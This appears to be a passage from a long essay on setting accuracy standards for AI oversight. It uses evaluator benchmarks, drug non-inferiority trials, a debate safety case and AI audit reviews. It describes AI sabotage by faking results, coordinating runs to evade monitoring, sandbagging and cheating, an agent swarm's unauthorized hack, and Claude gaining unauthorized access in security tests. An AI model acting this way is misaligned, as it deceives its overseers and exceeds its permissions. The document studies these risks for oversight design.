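| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1, but a judge that never reported a violation would be right 91.7% of the time, more often than either judge. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend for comparing how often different models misbehave. Oversight may call for a different balance between missed violations and false alarms. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better overseer only if a missed violation does more harm than four false alarms.

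### Evaluators that miss what they are looking for

In tau2-bench, a test of AI customer service, AI agents handle requests to an airline or a shop and can change the company's records, subject to a written policy. Im (2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* and scored each with four automatic evaluators. Two people then labeled a sample of 120. The sample overrepresented some kinds of conversation, so the study reports weighted agreement, which counts each labeled conversation in proportion to how many of the 2,160 it represents.

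| Weighted agreement with the human labels | Agent handled the task correctly | Agent complied with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0.818 | 0.653 |
| AI judge | 0.584 | 0.672 |
| AI judge with the policy document | 0.622 | 0.671 |
| Simple rule (did the agent change a record only when the task required it?) | 0.766 | 0.595 |
| Always answering yes | 0.568 | 0.688 |

On policy compliance, none of the four evaluators beat the trivial rule of calling every conversation compliant. Three of them would have met a target of 0.65, and so would the trivial rule. The sample is too small to show that the trivial rule is better, since its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.78. But the results give no reason to think the evaluators can recognize a violation.

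The individual errors are more alarming than the averages. In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent made a change it should not have, such as canceling a reservation against policy. The AI judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. A much stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when it had the policy, but it also marked 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right as failures.

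The low agreement may be partly due to the human labels. The two annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of conversations, even after meeting to clarify the criterion. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion, but some of the evaluators' apparent errors may still be cases where the policy can be read in more than one way.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even multiple-choice exams have faulty answer keys. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 of MMLU's questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The errors include unclear questions, questions with no correct option or several, and wrong options marked as correct. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong answer in the key.

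Errors in the answer key limit the score of anyone who answers correctly. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 questions out of 100. A reviewer who gets all 100 right scores 94%, while one who gets only 90 right but makes the same 6 mistakes as the key scores 96%. A target of 95% would pass the worse reviewer and fail the perfect one. MMLU's real limit is less precise, because a good reviewer may still match the key on an unclear question.

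AI judges could realistically share the answer key's mistakes, because they may have seen the key in training. Gema and colleagues found that in two subjects, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which suggests memorization. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels the study had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land also points out that developers rarely correct labels after release, and that later benchmarks copy the errors.

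Errors in the answer key matter more as AI improves, because they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of 152 apparent failures. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys, or automatic graders that didn't recognize a correct answer in a different form. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 37% of the five best models' errors on a difficult image benchmark were on images that AI judges considered mislabeled.

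Correcting errors in a test can change whether a model meets a fixed target. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections. The model would have missed a 75% target before the corrections and met it afterward. However, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, and they dropped the faulty ones, which left 116 of 202 questions. This procedure would have missed any errors in the answer key that the model's answers matched. An audit meant to decide whether a method meets a target should also check a sample of the answers marked right.

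### Targets that come from convention

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how researchers may choose a fixed target. The researchers built AI judges to rate the sources and political neutrality of chatbots' answers about the news. They wanted each judge to reach an F1 score above 0.70 against expert labels, because they take that level to indicate "moderate agreement for most everyday tasks". Their judges met this target, with weighted F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.97.

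The reason they give concerns how closely a judge matches experts. It leaves out how much harm a wrong rating does and whether missing a biased answer is worse than flagging a fair one. A score of 0.70 might be high enough for comparing chatbots over thousands of answers but far too low for deciding whether to publish a particular one.

Goldfarb and colleagues also set a minimum for agreement among the experts, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, following published guidance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the direction of political bias, the experts reached only 0.65, but Goldfarb and colleagues called this promising and still scored the judge against the experts' labels while continuing to refine the instructions. That is reasonable in research, but a minimum offers little protection if missing it has no consequence. They also acknowledge that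 expert consensus isn't the same as objective truth, and that another panel might have produced different labels.

The team's companion paper, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers a harder task, deciding whether evidence supports a factual claim. The team tested its judge on about 300 claims, 20% of which were unsupported. The last column of the table gives the scores, calculated from that share, that a judge would get by always answering "supported".

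| | AI judge | Always answering "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 50% |

If the 0.70 target applied here, the AI judge would pass on weighted F1 and narrowly fail on macro-F1. A judge that never looked at a claim would also pass on weighted F1. The AI judge's balanced accuracy shows that it does detect unsupported claims, which its accuracy of 74% would not suggest.

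Even these scores are uncertain, because the experts' agreement was only 0.39. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true. For 60% of these claims, the AI judge was right or the claim was open to dispute.

The test claims also seem to have been unusually hard. The scores imply that the AI judge rejected about a quarter of the supported claims. But when Wilde and colleagues used NewsBench to rate four chatbots, it labeled fewer than 5% of each chatbot's claims false. A score of 0.75 on the test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the judge is on ordinary claims.

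### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answer

The physicists could correct an answer key because they could solve the problems. On the work where oversight matters most, nobody can solve the problems, so there is no answer key and we can't measure accuracy to compare it with the target.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to estimate accuracy using experts who can't answer a question but can rule out some answers. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

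Each question has K options, and each option belongs to a different specialist's field. The experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks them whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the experimenter knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the experimenter knows only that that specialist's option is wrong, and records whether the AI chose it.

Let A be the AI's accuracy and h the share of these "no" questions on which the AI chose the option that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is right, its answer can't be the one ruled out, assuming that the specialist is right too. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of these, so the two coincide with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1):

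h = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

Solving for A gives:

A = 1 − (K − 1) × h

Yin and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of q, the share of questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option:

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Since q = 1 − h, the right side becomes (K − 1) − (K − 1) × h − (K − 2), which is again 1 − (K − 1) × h.

Suppose each question has four options and the AI chooses the ruled-out one on 6% of questions. Its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.06 = 82%. An experimenter who mistook its 94% rate of avoiding that option for accuracy would wrongly conclude that the AI had met a 90% target. Even an AI that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time.

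### What the estimate needs

The formula works only if the specialists rule out every wrong option equally often. Suppose an AI gets 18 questions out of 100 wrong and picks the tempting wrong option each time. If specialists ruled out only the obviously wrong options, h would be zero and the AI's estimated accuracy would be 100%. Picking the specialist at random prevents this, because the tempting option is then ruled out as often as the others.

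Random selection doesn't help if the specialist makes the same mistake as the AI. A specialist who falls for the tempting option will say yes, and the experimenter will count the AI's wrong answer as correct. Specialists can also wrongly rule out right answers, which makes the AI look worse than it is. With four options, each right answer per hundred ruled out this way lowers the estimate by three points. Yin and colleagues list biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields as problems for future versions to handle.

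The estimate also needs more data, because ruling out one option reveals less than giving the answer. To be as precise as a test with a full answer key, it needs this many times as many questions:

1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

With four options and 82% accuracy, the experimenter would need about 3.4 times as many. In one of the tests, a model had to identify a company's industry from 16 options and was right only about a fifth of the time. At that level, the experimenter would need roughly 70 times as many.

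The estimates were close on average but varied a lot. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% when graded with the full answer key. Estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Adding 300 ordinary answers and using more ruled-out options reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points.

No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from answer keys, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show that specialists can rule options out reliably. The method also needs questions that divide into separate fields. It might work for finding which part of a program contains a bug, because the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the bug is in theirs. It doesn't work for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because ruling out one of two options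 already gives the answer.

### Later outcomes and planted errors

Sometimes later events show whether a decision was right. Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 proposed software changes, and 9 of the approved changes cause a failure within a year. If every flawed change fails within that year, the other 891 approvals were right. But nobody runs the 100 rejected changes, so the company doesn't learn whether rejecting them was right. The reviewers' accuracy could be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%, and the company can't tell whether they met a 95% target.

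Many flaws also take more than a year to cause trouble, or never cause trouble that anyone traces back to the change. By the time an outcome is known, the harm has happened, and the company may have replaced the AI that the outcome was meant to test. Outcomes are most useful for frequent, reversible decisions with quick results and least useful for preventing a rare disaster.

An experimenter can measure reviewers' accuracy immediately by planting known flaws in otherwise ordinary work, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries, and counting how many the reviewers find. This measures only how well they catch the kinds of flaw the experimenter thought of, and an AI more capable than the experimenter may make other kinds.

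Planted errors may also be easier to spot. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the best reward model chose the right answer 98.4% of the time when the wrong answers came from a deliberately altered question. On math problems, where the wrong answers were models' own mistakes, it chose correctly 77.6% of the time. The subjects differ too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting. Sudhir and colleagues raise a related concern that a method tested by telling an AI to lie may do well only on subjects where the answers are already known.

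Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and also report 40 genuine ones. We can't tell from the planted errors how many genuine ones the reviewers missed. They missed 10 of 50 if they catch genuine errors at the same rate as planted ones, but 60 of 100 if they catch them at half that rate.

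## How should the standard be set when oversight is accepted for use?

A team choosing between oversight methods only has to know which is better, but to decide whether an AI system can act on a method's verdicts at all, it has to know how much harm the method's remaining errors would do.

Suppose an AI could make 1,000 software changes a month, worth a total of about $100,000 to a company, and 50 of them would contain a serious flaw. Method A would catch 30 of the flaws and Method B 40. The methods cost the same, and both raise few false alarms.

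| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes that get through | 20 | 10 |
| Monthly loss if each costs $3,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Monthly loss if each costs $20,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

Method B is better whatever a flaw costs. If a flaw costs $3,000, the company gains from letting the AI make the changes, even with Method A. If it costs $20,000, the company loses money with either method, so it shouldn't let the AI make the changes. Knowing that Method B catches a third more flaws than Method A doesn't help the company decide whether to let the AI make the changes.

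Drug regulators make both kinds of decision, and they have detailed rules for them.

### Comparing a new drug with an old one

The simplest drug trial compares a new drug with a placebo, a dummy treatment. If patients on the drug do better by more than chance would explain, the drug works. This corresponds to measuring how much better people do with AI assistance than without it.

When an effective treatment for a dangerous illness already exists, researchers can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with that treatment. The new drug may not cure more people, but it may have fewer side effects. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is "unacceptably worse" than the existing treatment (Fleming, 2007).

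In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two limits on how much worse a new drug may be:

- M1 is the old drug's whole effect compared with a placebo. A new drug that loses less than this still works better than a placebo.
- M2 is the largest loss that would be medically acceptable. It can't be larger than M1 and is usually smaller. For drugs meant to prevent deaths and heart attacks, it is usually half of M1.

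In a draft guideline, Europe's drug regulator, the EMA, similarly distinguishes "absolute efficacy" (efficacy over a presumed placebo) from "relative efficacy" (efficacy compared with an existing drug).

Setting M2 at half of M1 means that the new drug must preserve at least half of the old drug's effect:

Fraction preserved = (new drug − placebo) ÷ (old drug − placebo)

This is the same ratio as PGR, with the placebo in place of the weak supervisor and the old drug in place of the strong ceiling. But a non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so researchers have to estimate M1 from earlier trials.

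The FDA used these limits for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials of the existing drug, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The true figure could plausibly have been as low as 2.1 points, so the FDA used 2.1 as M1. Reteplase had to preserve at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial then ruled out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

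### The same result from three trials

A new drug passes only if the trial rules out a loss as large as the margin, so a measured loss smaller than the margin isn't enough. In one of the FDA's examples, an old drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%, so M1 is 10 points and M2 is 5. Suppose three companies test similar new drugs in trials of different sizes. In every trial, the new drug cures 39% of patients and the old one cures 40%.

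| Patients in each group | Largest plausible loss | What the trial shows |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.1 points | The new drug may not work at all |
| 300 | 8.8 points | It works, but may have lost more than half of the effect |
| 1,500 | 4.5 points | It preserves at least half of the effect |

The measured fraction preserved is 0.9 in all three trials. Researchers usually report PGR as this kind of measured fraction. Under the FDA's rules, a PGR of 0.9 from a small test might not even show that the student is better than its supervisor.

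The company has to set the margin before the trial. Otherwise, the company with 300 patients could see its result of 8.8 points and argue that a loss of 9 points was acceptable all along. A company that failed to show its drug was better also cannot pick a margin afterward and claim non-inferiority.

The FDA allows some flexibility with M2, which is a judgment about how much benefit is enough. It might accept a drug that preserves at least 48% of the old drug's effect even if the goal was 50%. It is much stricter about M1, because a drug that may be worse than the old one by M1 may not work at all. The FDA admits that it often settles for 50% partly because trials to show a higher fraction would be impractically large.

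### When a trial can't detect a bad drug

A non-inferiority trial can pass a useless new drug because the old drug didn't work on the patients in the trial either, which can't happen in an ordinary trial. The FDA therefore requires reasons to believe that the old drug had its usual effect, and that the trial could have detected a drug that didn't work. The FDA calls this ability assay sensitivity.

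The same problem could arise when an overseer reviews a new AI. Suppose unaided people found 50% of the flaws in an older AI's code and expert reviewers found 80%. A company requires any new method to preserve half of this 30-point advantage, so the method may do up to 15 points worse than the experts. A more capable AI then makes subtler mistakes, of which unaided people find 20% and experts 30%. A method that finds 16% would pass because it is only 14 points worse than the experts, even though unaided people find more.

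Streptokinase had a similar problem. As other care for heart attack patients improved, fewer patients died in the placebo groups, and a 2.1-percentage-point reduction in the death rate no longer looked realistic. For later drugs of this type, the FDA compared ratios of death rates, which had been more stable. Nobody has shown that any measure of oversight is similarly stable from one AI to the next.

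Careless work can also help a bad method pass. It tends to hide real differences, which makes a drug more likely to fail an ordinary trial but more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. Suppose attentive judges are right 90% of the time with an old oversight method and 80% with a new one, and the largest acceptable loss is 7 points. If judges click at random on 40% of two-choice questions, the scores fall to 74% and 68%. The measured loss is now 6 points, so with enough questions to rule out chance, the new method could pass even though the loss with attentive judges is 10 points.

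For some conditions, such as depression and pain, even effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. The FDA warns that matching an existing drug may therefore not show that a new drug works. Similarly, in experiments where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate between AIs lost most of its advantage over giving the judge no help. A new method that matches debate in that setting may therefore be no better than no help.

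AI researchers have an advantage over drug researchers because they can run laboratory tests with known answers, where having some judges work without help harms no one. The test can include unaided people, the old method and the new one, so researchers don't have to assume that the old method still works. Withholding help becomes an ethical problem only in live use, where switching off oversight could do real harm.

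### How each small loss can pass

A series of non-inferiority trials can gradually lower the standard, a drift statisticians call biocreep. Suppose the margin stays at 5 points and each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next. The first drug cures 40% of patients, the second 36% and the third 32%. A fourth that cures 28% is only 4 points worse than the third, but it is worse than a placebo, which cures 30%.

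It is usually slower than this example suggests, because a drug that is really 4 points worse would seldom pass. Such a drug would have about an 8% chance of passing a trial with 1,500 patients per group. But if many companies try, some inferior drugs will get through by luck. The FDA reduces the risk by requiring a comparison drug whose own effect is well established, preferably by placebo-controlled trials, so a drug that had passed only a non-inferiority trial would be a poor choice.

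Oversight could drift in the same way if each new overseer only had to do about as well as the last. Suppose expert reviewers catch 90% of serious errors. Developers replace them with people who have AI help, then with a series of AI reviewers, and accept any replacement that loses no more than 2 points. If each one loses exactly 2, the results are:

| Overseer | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
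| First | 90% | 10% |
| Second | 88% | 12% |
| Fourth | 84% | 16% |
| Sixth | 80% | 20% |
| Eleventh | 70% | 30% |

By the eleventh overseer, the share of missed errors has tripled, although every replacement passed its test. At two replacements a year, that would take five years. If developers had instead compared every overseer with the first and allowed a total loss of 5 points, the fourth overseer would have failed.

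Comparing with the first overseer doesn't help if that overseer also gets worse at judging newer AIs. If expert reviewers now catch only 60% of errors, a replacement that catches 55% would pass. To prevent this, the standard must not depend on how well any particular overseer does.

### A reviewer who fully understands

Google DeepMind's ideal is oversight as good as the judgment of a person who fully understands the AI's output. This standard is absolute, so it doesn't fall when an overseer gets worse or the AI's work gets harder to follow.

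Nobody can directly measure how close an oversight method comes to the absolute baseline when no person fully understands the output. Experimenters could approximate that baseline on a few cases, for example by giving a group of specialists three months to study one AI-written research result, then checking whether assisted reviewers had reached the same verdict in an afternoon. But three months may not be enough for the most important results.

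In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues set the more practical goal of making people and AI together more accurate than either alone. They call this goal a moving target, because the AI's help stopped working as people gained practice. The goal can also be too low. If people are right 40% of the time and the AI 45%, a combination that is right 50% of the time would meet it.

### A safety case with the number left blank

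Another approach starts from the harm errors could do. Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does AI research inside the company that built it. All four authors then worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

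In their example, the AI works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, give it perhaps 12 hours to run experiments and write a paper, and then reset the data center. The main danger is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, developers train it through debate, with rewards meant to favor correct answers, and keep training it while it is in use.

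The safety case has to establish four claims:

1. Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
2. An AI that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the AI is in use.
4. An AI with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim connects accuracy to harm. Because Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors the judges will miss, they assume that every error does as much damage as possible. They define Z as the number of bad actions the AI would need for successful sabotage. The error rate is low enough if the AI is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

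They don't assign numbers to ε or Z. For illustration, suppose the AI takes 10,000 actions in a run, sabotage requires at least 50 bad ones, and each action has the same independent chance of being bad.

| Error rate | Average number of bad actions | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | about half |
| 0.4% | 40 | about 7% |
| 0.3% | 30 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A developer who could accept a risk of 1 in 2,000 per run would set a fixed target of 99.7% accuracy. This target depends on the stakes and on how much the AI does. If the AI took 100,000 actions in a run, the target would have to be about ten times stricter.

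A deceptive AI might behave well for weeks and then take many bad actions in one run, rather than spreading its errors randomly. Continued training is supposed to catch this, and resetting the data center is supposed to stop the AI from building on earlier sabotage. If it could coordinate five runs, an error rate of 0.3% would give it about 150 bad actions, three times as many as it needs. Buhl and colleagues say the argument works only if each run is isolated.

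People also can't check the error rate directly, because the AI is meant for questions they can't answer. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process that examines every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to rule on each path through them. This process is too large to run, but they hope to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers. They would still have to show that those answers are mostly true, which depends on good human judgment. Trial debates on math questions could test that judgment, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. They list as an open problem how to know what level of consistent human error is "low enough".

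They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also covers only low-stakes uses, where it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm. If a single action could cause a disaster, Z would be 1, and at an error rate of 0.3%, the AI would take its first bad action after about 330 actions on average.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. In established industries, engineers use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI safety cases have instead tended to justify a system after developers have built it. A developer who writes the argument last can fit the standard to the results, like a drug company that picks its margin after a trial.

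### Low risk from limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this general kind about the company's own models. It bases its assessment of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, on eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that if severe misalignment had gone unnoticed, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Phrases like these are hard to use as a standard, because two readers can agree that a risk is low and have very different numbers in mind.

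METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

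The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. After seeing examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether its overseer is good or bad, so the low risk is no evidence that the oversight works. A safety argument based on the AI's weakness also stops applying when a more capable model arrives. A company that took the absence of disasters as proof of good oversight might not discover its mistake until it first needed the oversight to work.

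Setting a threshold in advance isn't enough if people can't tell whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, published in November, examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but readers then have to check whether the models would have passed under the old one.

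### When the evidence is too long to read

Sometimes people can't read all the material they have to judge. METR had this problem in 2026 when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They also left about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission.

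A transcript of one million tokens has roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. METR had AI agents do most of the analysis, which cost about $400,000.

The gain over unassisted investigators is almost meaningless here. They could have read only a tiny part of the evidence, so AI help would look like a huge improvement even if many of its conclusions were wrong. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also said its investigation wasn't robust to the AI analysts being deceptive.

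People could still check a random sample. A team of five could read 20 transcripts of a million tokens each in about five weeks and compare their conclusions with the AI's. But even if the AI had made no serious errors on those 20, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on METR's collection of shorter transcripts, already labeled by people, in which AI agents had sometimes cheated on a task or hidden their abilities. With false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the cheating and about 80% of the cases of hidden ability. The researchers concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case.

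Suppose an auditor with these error rates reads 10,000 transcripts, and in 100 of them an agent hides its abilities. It flags 80 of those and 495 innocent ones, 575 in all. It has missed 20 cases, and only about one flag in seven is correct. But a researcher who knows the auditor's error rates can still work out how common the behavior is:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of cases caught − false alarm rate) = (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%

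So the same auditor can be adequate for measuring a problem but not for preventing it. Even the estimate depends on error rates that may change with new material. If the false alarm rate had risen to 6% without the researcher noticing, the same calculation would give 2.3%.

Anthropic had a similar experience with transcripts of its own models. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in one of the transcripts that an AI-run search had wrongly left out.

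Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is evidence that the search can detect such incidents, much like assay sensitivity in a drug trial. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside company and were alike, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

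### What each yardstick offers at the moment of acceptance

One argument for accepting any real improvement over unassisted review is that the AI's work will often go ahead anyway. If assisted reviewers catch more errors than unaided ones, waiting for something better lets more errors through. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued similarly about the FDA's draft rules. It said that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough, because a trial's main purpose is to show that a drug works. It objected to M2 as a subjective choice that people often understand poorly.

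The FDA answers that these trials have no placebo group precisely because the old drug prevents serious harm. It would make little sense to spare patients a placebo during the trial and then approve a drug that loses most of the old drug's protection. The agency also cites a 1995 US government policy that a new treatment should be as effective as existing ones if the disease is life-threatening or contagious. Oversight that protects the public from a dangerous AI is more like these exceptions than like a new headache pill.

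Accepting a better method may also lead a company to give the AI more work. Suppose 5% of an AI's changes are flawed and unaided reviewers catch half of the flaws. If the AI makes 1,000 changes, 25 flawed ones get through. With assistance, reviewers catch 80%, so the company lets the AI make 5,000 changes. Now 50 flawed changes get through, twice as many as before.

A standard based on the fraction of the gap recovered accounts for what is possible, whereas a fixed target may be higher than even experts can reach. When a trusted process already exists, requiring its replacement to preserve most of its benefit also protects something of proven value. However, a low ceiling may be a good reason not to let the AI act. If the best available reviewers miss 15% of dangerous actions, a method that does almost as well is still dangerous.

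Of the three options, only a fixed target can follow directly from how much harm is tolerable, as it does in the debate safety case. It also doesn't fall when overseers get worse. But someone has to measure accuracy on the work the AI will actually do. If they can't, they may test easier questions or settle for a vague word like "unlikely".

Rejecting a method that misses the target helps only if the AI then stops acting. Suppose the target is 95% accuracy, assisted reviewers reach 93%, and the company goes back to unaided reviewers who are right 80% of the time. Enforcing the target then raises errors from 7 to 20 per hundred. A company that adopts a target has to decide in advance what it will do if no method meets it.

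How much evidence people demand also depends on how hard they think the problem is. In an August 2026 debate recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, a coauthor of the debate safety case, indicated strong disagreement.

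People who disagree this much can draw opposite conclusions from the same test. Suppose a safe oversight method would pass a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. An optimist who starts 80% confident that a method is safe will be 95% confident after it passes. A skeptic who starts at 5% will reach only 20%. To persuade the skeptic, developers need a test that unsafe methods rarely pass. If unsafe methods passed only 1% of the time, a pass would raise the skeptic's confidence from 5% to 83%.
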